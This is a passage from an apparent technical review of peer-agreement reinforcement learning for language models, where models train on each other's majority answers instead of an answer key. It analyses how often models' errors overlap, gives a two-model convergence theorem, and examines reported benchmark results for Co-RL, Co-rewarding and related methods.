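When questions have ten options and wrong answers are random, frequent joint failure causes a loss of less than two points. But the extra options don't help if all the models that get a question wrong choose the same option. In that case s is 100%, as it is for yes-or-no questions.

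### How often wrong models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured s on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the team took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

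When two models both failed a question, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. In the four-option example with 30% joint failure, an s of 60% means that 74% of matching answers are right, compared with 83% if wrong answers are random. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both failed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

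In specialised fields, models' errors can overlap even more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions from the ten-option test MMLU-Pro that all 37 models in the comparison got wrong. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions. Choosing questions that every model got wrong also selects for faulty answer keys, so some of these "errors" may be correct answers.

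*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that combines joint failure with matching wrong answers. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers per question for any two models. The measure is the share of pairings with at least one wrong answer in which both models give the same wrong answer. In the example with 30% joint failure and an s of 60%, the measure is 18% out of 50%, or 36%. If the models made errors independently at the same rates and picked their wrong answers at random on four-option questions, it would be about 8%.

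### How often two models fail together

Yang and colleagues measured overlap on 500 problems from the harder levels of MATH before any reinforcement learning. Each model answered once per problem, with some randomness in its choice of words. They compared twelve pairs, each consisting of one model sampled twice, two models from the same family, or two models from different families.

Exactly one model was right on 29% to 33% of the problems for pairs from different families, and on 19% to 25% for a model paired with itself. We can work out what independence would predict from Cohen's κ, which the team also reports. This measure compares the observed rate c with the rate c₀ that independent errors would give:

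κ = 1 − c/c₀, so c₀ = c/(1 − κ).

The result is between 45% and 51% for all twelve pairs, so choosing a partner from another family closes only about 30% of the gap between a model paired with itself and a pair with independent errors. The next table gives the figures for five pairs. Its last column is calculated from the others.

| Pair | Exactly one right | Expected if independent | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Shared answers that are right |
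|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sampled twice | 19.0% | 45% | 25.4% | 5.2% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | 24.2% | 49% | 30.2% | 3.8% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4% | 51% | 28.6% | 1.8% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, sampled twice | 22.0% | 50% | 37.4% | 4.4% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B | 31.2% | 50% | 37.0% | 2.4% | 93% |

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 57% accuracy and were both wrong on 28.6% of the problems, close to the example with 60% accuracy and 30% joint failure. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only about 18%. Llama failed on roughly four fifths of the problems that Qwen got wrong. Yet when the two models agreed, their answer was right 96% of the time, because the problems were open-ended and had many possible wrong answers. They gave the same wrong answer on only 6% of the problems that both failed, compared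 with 20% when Qwen2.5-7B was paired with itself.

The 96% probably overstates the quality of the rewards. Many of the shared right answers must come from easy problems, where all of a model's rollouts tend to agree, so GRPO makes no update. These figures also describe single answers, while Co-RL uses majority answers as targets. Majority voting removes a model's occasional errors but not its consistent ones, so two models' majority answers may overlap more than their single answers do.

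In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors on five sets of maths and science questions, using much larger models. The correlation averaged 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from four developers. In the yes-or-no example with 60% accuracy, shared answers would be right 62%, 63% and 63% of the time at these correlations, compared with 69% if errors were independent. So when only one wrong answer is possible, agreement with a model from another family is only slightly more reliable than agreement between one model's repeated answers.

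The models from different developers had less correlated errors on average than the Qwen models, but only because of two of the five problem sets, one of which had just 30 problems. On the other three sets, their errors were slightly more correlated.

Liu also had four models from different developers answer each question once. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 77% on GPQA's science questions and 70% on MMLU-Pro. Some of these shared errors may be grading errors. The panel's majority answer was right on just 46% of MMLU-Pro, which is low for models this strong, and two of the six unanimous errors on GPQA were correct answers in a different format.

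*Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a similar difference among 17 models that answer questions about images, with a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Together, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

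### More accurate models, more similar mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a fair comparison has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that does this, called CAPA:

κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often the two models would agree if they kept their accuracies but their errors fell on random questions and spread evenly over the wrong options. This is close to classical independence. In the four-option example with 30% joint failure and an s of 60%, both models are right on 50% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 18%, so they agree on 68%. Independent models would agree on 36% + 16%/3, or about 41%, which makes the score 0.45. The full measure uses the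 probability that each model assigns to every option instead of only its top choice.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, sorting the models into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared only models from different developers, so that one company's related models couldn't produce the result. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

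Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a simpler measure. On HELM, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the increase was 13.5 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 points, sharing an architecture added 7.6, and the same increase in both models' accuracy added 5. With peer-agreement rewards, replacing a weak peer with a stronger one may therefore improve the peer's answers but make its remaining errors harder to detect.

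### Why errors overlap

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) attributes correlated errors to similar training data or architectures. Different developers train on much of the same public text, so a common misconception on the web or a textbook convention can reach all of their models. Liu describes a physics problem on which all four models made the same modelling assumption and counted 2,500 revolutions in a particle accelerator instead of 3,536. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture, even from a transformer to Mamba, may not make a model's errors different enough. They also found a stronger trend towards similar mistakes among models trained to follow instructions.

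Some overlap in errors comes from the difficulty of the questions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examines copies of one model in the card game Hanabi, where each copy has to judge what a teammate knows. A statistical model that included only the difficulty of each teammate and the accuracy of the language model predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as would be expected if errors were independent. Mixing different models removes the extra overlap that comes from using copies, but the models still share errors on cases that are hard for all of them.

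These causes have different effects on training. If a problem is merely difficult, two models may fail in different ways, and neither receives a reward for its wrong answer. A shared misconception is worse because both models give the same wrong answer and receive the full reward. An error in the answer key doesn't harm training on agreement, which doesn't use the key. It only inflates the measured overlap between the models' errors.

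### Whether partial independence is enough

Full independence may not be necessary. Classical results based on weak dependence or expansion allow some overlap, and language models have also improved in experiments by learning from models that differ from them only partly. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models started at an average accuracy of 75.1% and gained 7.4 points, though their teachers were only 4.1 points more accurate than they were at the start. Gains were larger when the two models were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the team controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

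Goel and colleagues also examined test questions that the teacher got right but the student got wrong even when trained on true labels. After training on the teacher's labels instead, the student got 42% of them right. They conclude that the student had learned something new from the teacher. This supports the idea behind peer rewards, although the student trained directly on the teacher's labels and didn't have to produce a matching answer first.

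Liu's results suggest that the benefit of voting among different models depends on the task. On AIME 2024, it was 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate than voting among repeated answers from one model, with the voters' average accuracy held equal. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the contrast between the two years could partly be due to chance.

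Peer rewards are therefore most likely to work on open-ended maths problems, where models from different families often fail together but seldom give the same wrong answer. Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions offer much less protection against shared wrong answers. Before training a pair of models, a developer could measure how much their errors overlap on a sample of questions with known answers. Liu estimates that a few hundred questions are enough to predict how accurate a panel's majority answer will be.

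## Starting accuracy and the missing labels

Blum and Mitchell needed only a slight bias towards the true rules, which a few labelled examples could supply. With peer-agreement rewards, that bias must come from what the models learned in pretraining. Even if it favours the right answer to one question, it can favour a wrong answer to another.

### Two models and one question

Yang and colleagues extend their analysis of one model on a single question to two models, A and B, whose rollouts end in the right answer with probabilities p_A and p_B. As before, they treat all wrong answers as the same answer and leave out clipping and the KL penalty for diverging from a reference model. Both models have the same learning rate and the same odd number of independent rollouts, and they follow the average update in the limit of very small steps.

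If each model trains on its own majority answer, a chance above one half rises to 1 and a chance below one half falls to 0. If each model trains on the other's majority answer, the chances change at the rates

dp_A/dt = q(p_A) φ(p_B) and dp_B/dt = q(p_B) φ(p_A).

Here φ(p) is the probability that a majority vote is right minus the probability that it is wrong, so it is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below. The factor q(p) is always positive, but it is small when a model nearly always gives the same answer, because GRPO makes no update when all rollouts agree. So B's vote determines whether A's chance of being right rises or falls, and A's own rollouts affect only how fast it changes. With three rollouts, φ(p) is 6p² − 4p³ − 1 and q(p) is proportional to p²(1 − p)².

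By the theorem, both chances go to 1 if p_A + p_B starts above 1, and both go to 0 if the sum starts below 1. When both chances start on the same side of one half, this follows because both models' votes push in the same direction. If A starts above one half and B below, A's votes pull B up while B's votes pull A down. Both chances then rise to 1 if B crosses one half first, and fall to 0 if A does.

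To find out which one crosses first, Yang and colleagues define a function F(p) that is zero at one half, grows towards both ends and has the same value at p and 1 − p. Its slope is φ(p)/q(p). As A trains, F(p_A) therefore changes at the rate

(φ(p_A)/q(p_A)) × q(p_A) φ(p_B) = φ(p_A) φ(p_B).

The same calculation for B gives the same product, so F(p_A) − F(p_B) stays constant during training. If A starts further from one half than B, this difference is positive. A then cannot reach one half, where F has its minimum of zero, because the difference would no longer be positive, so B must cross first. A starts further away exactly when p_A − ½ > ½ − p_B, or equivalently, when p_A + p_B > 1.

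Yang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an extreme case. On half of the questions A has a chance of 0.9 and B has 0.2, and on the other half the chances are reversed. Each model starts with an average accuracy of 55%. Training on its own votes, each would keep only the half on which it started at 0.9 and finish at 50%. With cross-supervision, the chances sum to 1.1 on every question, so both models reach 100%. For groups of three rollouts, F works out (up to a constant factor) as

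F(p) = 1/s − 2 ln s − 6.77, with s = p(1 − p),

and we can use it to trace the path. The stronger model's chance dips from 0.9 to about 0.86 while the weaker one's climbs from 0.2 to 0.5, and then both rise.

### When cross-supervision loses an answer

Suppose A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.3. If each trains on its own votes, A goes to 1 and B to 0, so one model learns the right answer. With cross-supervision, their starting values sum to 0.9 and both go to 0. Again with three rollouts, B has risen only to about 0.32 by the time A has fallen to 0.5, and both decline from then on.

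By the theorem, Co-RL enlarges the set of starting points from which both models reach the right answer. It also enlarges, by the same amount, the set from which both reach the wrong answer. The next table compares the two schemes, assuming every combination of p_A and p_B is equally likely.

| Starting chances | Share of questions | Final accuracy, own votes | Final accuracy, peer's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
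| Both above ½ | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| One above ½, sum above 1 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| One above ½, sum below 1 | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Both below ½ | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% |

The starting accuracy also averages 50%, so neither scheme would improve on it.

The schemes differ only on disputed questions, where one model is above one half and the other below. Training each model on its own votes leaves one of the two right, while cross-supervision brings both to the answer of the more consistent one. The gain from cross-supervision on disputed questions is therefore the chance that the right model is the more consistent one, minus one half. If 30% of questions are disputed and the right model is more consistent on 80% of them, cross-supervision finishes nine percentage points ahead. At 60% it is three points ahead, and at 40% it is three points behind.

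Models therefore have to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Yang and colleagues' figures on error overlap can't show whether this holds, because each model answered each problem only once, and a single answer doesn't show whether the model had a 0.6 or a 0.9 chance of giving that answer.

The threshold of 1 also depends on equal learning rates. A model that changes slowly keeps its answer for longer, which gives the other more time to adopt it. If A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.3, with three rollouts, both models would end up right if B learned at least 4.5 times as fast as A. If A didn't change at all, B would always move to A's majority answer. Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate for all the language models they trained with Co-RL, but the same rate may not change two different models equally fast.

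### Several wrong answers

The theorem is too pessimistic about open-ended questions because it treats all wrong answers as one. Suppose B's wrong rollouts, 70% of the total, are spread evenly over seven different numbers. The right answer is then B's most frequent, at 30%, while each wrong answer gets 10%. A therefore usually learns the right answer from B's vote, and both models improve. The loss at 0.6 and 0.3 occurs only if a wrong answer wins B's vote and A sometimes gives that answer too. Among the models compared in the last section, such matching errors were rare on open-ended maths problems and common on multiple-choice tests.

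*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the self-agreement result that allows many wrong answers. If the majority answer stays the same throughout training and its share keeps growing, the policy converges on that answer, even if it started with far less than half of the rollouts.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often a model's most frequent answer to a problem is right when only a minority of its answers are. Eight models answered each of 1,171 maths, science and general-knowledge problems eight times. In such cases, the most frequent answer was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought first, and 14.4% of the time for the other models, a difference that could be due to chance. One half was thus a reasonable threshold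 for these models. It fits less well for a weak model on very hard problems, as in TTRL's run on AIME 2024, where the model's answers were much more scattered.

### Transfer between questions

He and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems, one at a time, with 100 passes over each. They rewarded confidence instead of agreement with a vote. On 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. This is close to what the one-question analysis predicts for self-agreement.

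But training on one question also changes the answers to others. He and colleagues trained the same model separately on six problems for which the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. In a larger test, they selected 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was nearly always wrong and trained on its votes. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. They argue that training makes the model give its most common answer more often, even on problems outside the training set, which helps wherever that answer is already right. They also cite work that attributes early gains of this kind to learning the correct output format.

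The one-question analysis therefore can't predict the result of a whole training run. Co-RL's main experiments made only two passes through the questions, far too few for the updates on a single question to move its chance of a correct answer all the way to 0 or 1.

Omitting clipping and the KL penalty probably matters less. Clipping mainly affects the speed of training. For a fixed target answer and reference model, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of the target answer by e^(1/β), where β is the penalty's weight. An answer with a 60% chance can therefore rise only to about 80% if β is 1, but above 99.99% if β is 0.1. Only a heavy penalty would keep a wrong answer from becoming nearly certain, and it would limit right answers just as much.

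### Why average accuracy is not enough

In the classical setting, a single rule labels every example. So when the views are conditionally independent, co-training can correct even the examples the first predictor got wrong, as long as that predictor has a small overall bias towards the true rule.

In the one-question analysis, each question has its own two stable outcomes, so ten unrelated questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of right and wrong answers that all earn the full reward. In Blum and Mitchell's graph, each question would be a separate component, and a label in one component would give no information about the others. Transfer between questions connects some components, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

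Two models with the same average accuracy can reach very different accuracies after training on their own majority votes. A model with a 60% chance of being right on every question would rise to 100%. A model that is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest would stay at 60%.

He and colleagues propose a practical test of how good a starting point a pretrained model is. They train the model on its own majority answers and count the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. In their fastest setting, seven models from three families lasted between 14 and 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with an answer key. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. He and colleagues say the test needs no true labels, but they define a correct reward as one that matches the reward from the true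 answer, so counting the steps does require an answer key.

### Confidently wrong models

A majority vote measures a model's confidence by how often it gives the same answer. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) states that this frequency can stand for the chance of being right only if the spread of the model's answers reflects its uncertainty about the correct one. More rollouts give a more precise estimate of which answer the model prefers, but they can't show when that answer is wrong.

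On many benchmarks, frequency separates right answers from wrong ones. Althoubi measured how often a right answer had more agreement behind it than a wrong one. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 92% to 95% on MATH-500 and 81% to 87% on four other benchmarks. For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA's science questions, it was only 60.5%, where chance is 50%. These figures mix easy and hard problems, and easy problems have both more agreement and more right answers. Co-RL depends on comparing two models on the same disputed question. Such a question is hard enough for one of them to fail, so the right model's advantage is probably smaller there.

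Better reasoning makes wrong answers rarer but more likely to match. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, using the same weights, so Althoubi could isolate its effect. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. But for the 8B model, the chance that two wrong answers to a problem were identical rose from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 and from 65% to 77% on GPQA. This chance rose in all ten comparisons between the two modes.

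A peer would then have fewer mistakes to correct, but the remaining ones would be harder to outvote. If a model gives the right answer in 5% of its rollouts and the same wrong answer in all the others, the theorem requires its peer to be right more than 95% of the time. Giving more weight to confident rollouts is unlikely to help much. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

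Other studies ask models to state their confidence as a percentage. This evidence is less direct, because a vote relies on how often an answer appears, and it is also mixed. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models were 88% confident in their answers on average. The correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being right was 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in their right answers and in their wrong ones.

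*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares fifteen models by their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated.

Models also give many wrong answers with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 167 wrong answers from six developers' models and found that 120 (72%) had a confidence of about 80% or more. A provisional rescoring lowered that share to about half.

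The most dangerous errors for peer rewards are those that several models share. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions in which a wrong option was more popular than the right one. When the models picked a highly popular option, their average confidence was 52% and their accuracy was 2.7%. About 29% of the errors were on questions that the same model answered correctly when all the wrong options were less popular than the right one, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain those errors. Two models that favor the same popular option could both start with accuracy far below one half, and then neither could recover the right answer from its own votes or the other's.

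### What a few labels could restore

Language models are sometimes confidently wrong, but the theory of expansion assumed learners that never are. Checking a model against a small set of known correct answers can show how often its confident answers are wrong.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested how much damage wrong training targets do. Three Qwen3 models trained on their own majority answers improved for a while, then deteriorated quickly. Training remained stable when the team excluded every question with a wrong majority answer. That experiment required a complete answer key, so the team then asked which questions are most worth labelling when only some can be labelled.

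Their measure is the distance between the advantages GRPO would compute from the true answer and those it computes from the majority answer. In the earlier example, where the true answer is 12 and four rollouts end in 12, 15, 15 and 15, using the majority answer reverses the sign of every advantage, so the distance is 4, the largest possible for a group of four. If the rollouts end in 20, 15, 15 and 15, none of them earns a reward under the true answer, so those advantages are all zero and the distance is only 2. A label would prevent a bad update in both cases, but only in the first would it also produce a good one.

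Wang and colleagues found that labels chosen by this measure helped most. Training still collapsed when labels were chosen in other ways, including at random. Computing the measure requires the true answer, so their practical method, CARE, estimates it with two small classifiers that learn from the labels acquired so far. The first uses features of the rollouts, such as their length and how the answers are distributed, to predict whether the majority answer is right. CARE trains on the most reliable majority answers, giving less weight to those with lower predicted reliability. Among questions with unreliable majority answers, the second classifier picks those that would benefit most from a true answer, and CARE drops the others. With true answers for 20% of the questions, CARE did better than TTRL across model sizes and families, and came much closer to the results of training with a full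 answer key.

CARE still uses a model's own votes, but labels could help in a similar way when the targets come from peers. For example, three models could use tri-training's acceptance test. If they all answer 200 questions with known answers, and two of them agree on 150 but get nine of those wrong, the estimated error of their shared answers is 6%, give or take about four points. The program could repeat this estimate during training and stop using the pair's shared answers to teach the third model when the error rises too far. Keeping the 200 questions out of the reinforcement learning would avoid tri-training's overly low error estimates, although the models may have seen some of the questions in pretraining.

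The same 200 questions could show whether cross-supervision is likely to help a particular pair of models. Each model would answer every question several times. If 60 questions are disputed and the right model is more consistent on 42 of them, the estimated share is 70%, with a margin of about 12 points. That would be good evidence that the true share is above one half, at least for questions of the same kind. Cross-supervision would still teach both models the wrong answer on unlabelled questions where the wrong model is more consistent, and the estimate would not identify those questions.

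## Measured accuracy and stability of peer-agreement training

Yang and colleagues ran their main trials of Co-RL on two pairs of language models, Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained both pairs on the harder levels of MATH using Co-RL+, the variant with reworded questions. They then measured each model's accuracy on seven benchmarks, three in maths (GSM8K's grade-school problems, MATH-500 and AMC), three in programming (HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench) and one in science (GPQA). The table gives the averages over all seven.

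| Model | Before training | Own votes (TTRL) | True answers | Co-RL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.1% | 47.7% |

Co-RL+ raised every model's average score by 3.0 to 7.9 points. It beat the best other label-free method for each model by 0.8 to 2.0 points. The methods compared included two that reward a model's confidence and Zhang and colleagues' version II, which uses a slowly updated teacher. Although all the training questions were maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B also improved at programming, for example from 73.4% to 79.7% on HumanEval.

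### Better than the answer key?

Co-RL+ also outperformed training with a ground-truth reward for all four models. More accurate labels can't explain this, because the answer key is right whenever a partner's vote is right, apart from occasional mistakes in the key.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Co-RL+'s average lead depends on GPQA. Training on true answers scored 0.4 to 1.9 points higher on all three maths benchmarks and two of the three programming ones. Co-RL+ scored 1.2 points higher on LiveCodeBench and 7.1 points higher on GPQA, a difference of 14 of GPQA's 198 questions. The model trained on true answers scored 24.2% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Without GPQA, the averages are 63.5% for true answers and 62.8% for Co-RL+.

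The other three models still lead without GPQA, but only by 0.8 to 1.4 points. Some of the ground-truth runs also look weak. Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.9% on GSM8K before training on true answers and 82.7% afterwards. Yang and colleagues give one score per model and method, so we can't tell how much scores vary between training runs. A fairer baseline for Co-RL+ would also train on the reworded questions, using their true answers. The results support the claim that Co-RL+ came close to ground-truth training under this recipe, but they are weak evidence that training on a partner's votes works better than training on true answers.

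### What the partner contributes

Co-RL trains two models. To test whether the same computing power would achieve as much without any exchange of answers, Yang and colleagues also trained both models of each pair separately with TTRL. They then evaluated every method by taking a vote over eight answers per test question, using eight from a single model or four from each model in a pair. The averages below cover the three maths benchmarks.

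| | TTRL | Co-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.8% | 59.9% |
| The two together | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.5% | 63.6% |
| The two together | 69.7% | 72.3% |

Co-RL scores higher in every row, so training a second model and pooling its answers can't account for the whole gain. But the largest difference, ten points for Llama-3.2-3B, is doubtful. It comes mostly from GSM8K, where the TTRL model scored 65.7% with a vote over eight answers. In the main trials, the TTRL version of the same model scored 77.9% on GSM8K without a vote. Voting normally raises accuracy, so the 65.7% score is probably due to a problem with that TTRL run or its evaluation. On the other two benchmarks, Co-RL's lead for this model averages about four points.

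A partner can be weaker than the model it supervises and still improve it. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B together, the smaller model's average across seven benchmarks rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, and the larger model's rose from 50.4% to 57.4%. When the smaller model served only as a teacher, the larger one reached 55.8%, less than a point above TTRL. Mutual training may have done better because the teacher's votes improved as the student did.

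The three-model ring also improved all its members. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with Qwen3-1.7B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini or IBM's Granite-3.3-2B as the third model. All five models' averages matched or exceeded those from ground-truth training. Four also exceeded their TTRL averages, and Qwen3-1.7B tied with TTRL at 47.3%.

There is less evidence from outside mathematics. In one comparison, the team trained on a mixture of maths, programming and general questions to match the setup of CoMAS, a method in which several models discuss a problem and a language model judges their contributions. Co-RL averaged 63.0% on the CoMAS benchmarks, compared with 58.9% for CoMAS and 56.9% before training. Most of the gain came from maths and programming. On two science benchmarks, Co-RL improved on the untrained model by less than a percentage point.

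Yang and colleagues also tested pairs of models that answer questions about images. They trained four such models on two collections of questions, and Co-RL did better than TTRL in six of the eight comparisons. The clearest case was Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one of the collections, where TTRL reduced its average from 51.9% to 48.0% and Co-RL raised it to 54.4%. The questions were again mathematical, so the results extend the evidence to a new kind of model more than to a new subject.

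### Do models that disagree more also learn more?

Yang and colleagues compared three designs that make the partners progressively more different. In the first, two copies of the same model supervise each other. The second pairs models from different families, and the third, Co-RL+, also rewords the questions. Average accuracy over the four models rose with each step, from 47.9% for TTRL to 49.8% for Co-RL+. The last step added little for Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 58.2% with a Llama partner and the original wording, and 58.3% with reworded questions.

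The team measured how much the two partners differed by how often their majority answers matched. By the end of training, average agreement was 79.8% for two copies of a model, 68.4% for models from different families and 60.4% for Co-RL+. (Under TTRL a model supervises itself, so agreement is 100%.) Across the twelve results (three designs for each of four models), more disagreement went with a larger gain over TTRL, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation is based on comparisons of designs within each model, so differences between strong and weak models don't explain it.

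A correlation this high suggests, but does not show, that disagreement caused the gains. Each design changes several things at once. When Llama-3.1-8B trains with Qwen2.5-7B instead of a copy of itself, its partner disagrees with it more often and is also better at maths. Rewording lowers agreement, but it also gives one model new texts written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The twelve results are not all independent, because two partners trained in the same run necessarily have the same agreement rate. And the relation must fail at some point, since a partner that answered at random would disagree nearly all the time and provide no useful training signal.

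A better test would compare equally accurate partners whose errors overlap to different degrees. One of Yang and colleagues' comparisons comes fairly close. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.4% after training with Qwen2.5-3B and 58.2% after training with Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, the Llama model scored lower than Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, the benchmark closest to the training questions (49.6% against 55.8%). So the more different partner helped slightly more, even though its answers on that benchmark were worse. This is the best evidence in the trials that difference itself matters, but it is a gap of only 0.8 points between single scores.

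### Co-rewarding's results

Zhang and colleagues report that Co-rewarding beat other label-free methods by an average of 3.31 points on several maths benchmarks, and by 7.49 points on Llama-3.2-3B. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH, Co-rewarding matched training with an answer key in some cases but not others.

| Training reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
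| True answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| The model's own votes | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Low entropy (a form of confidence) | 80.2% | 87.2% | 49.5% | 15.6% |
| Version I (two wordings) | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Version II (slow teacher) | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Version III (both) | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

On MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, all three versions score lower than training with the answer key. On AIME 2024 they also score lower than training with the model's own votes, although that set has only 30 problems. They lead by four to six points on GSM8K. Combining the two ideas in version III didn't reliably improve on using either one alone.

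GSM8K is a poor measure of reasoning for this model. Before training, the model solved 72.4% of MATH-500's competition problems but only 27.8% of GSM8K's much easier ones. It could presumably do the arithmetic but failed to give its answers in the expected form. A reward for low entropy, which doesn't compare answers, raised the model's GSM8K score to 87.2%, almost exactly its score after training with true answers. Much of the improvement on GSM8K therefore probably comes from learning to finish a response properly, which many kinds of reward can produce.

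Yang and colleagues independently tested version II as a comparison method. It scored an average of 47.5% across their four models and seven benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for TTRL. It scored higher than TTRL on the two larger models and lower on the two smaller ones, including Llama-3.2-3B, the model on which Zhang and colleagues report their largest advantage. The two teams used different benchmarks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the slow teacher's accuracy advantage did not carry over to the new tests.

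### Fine-tuning on a panel's answers

Liu tested peer agreement without reinforcement learning, using two models from the Qwen2.5 family. Each model answered each of 6,000 GSM8K questions eight times. A program kept up to two solutions per question whose final answer matched a target, and the model then trained on those solutions by learning to predict the next word. The target was the model's own majority answer, the consensus of three peers (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B) or the true answer. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

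| Model and target | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, own majority answer | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B, peers' consensus | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B, true answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 7B, own majority answer | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| 7B, peers' consensus | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 7B, true answer | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

On MATH-500, the small model gained three times as much from its peers' consensus as from its own votes, and nearly as much as from true answers, but it lost accuracy on the other two benchmarks. Liu attributes the advantage to peers that make different mistakes. A simpler explanation may be that the peers' answers were more accurate, since two of the three peers had more than four times as many parameters as the student and had specialised in mathematics. The 7B results also fit this explanation, because the peers' consensus had no advantage on MATH-500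 once the student was as large as its peers. Liu interprets these results as a sign that a stronger model's votes are already reliable enough to learn from.

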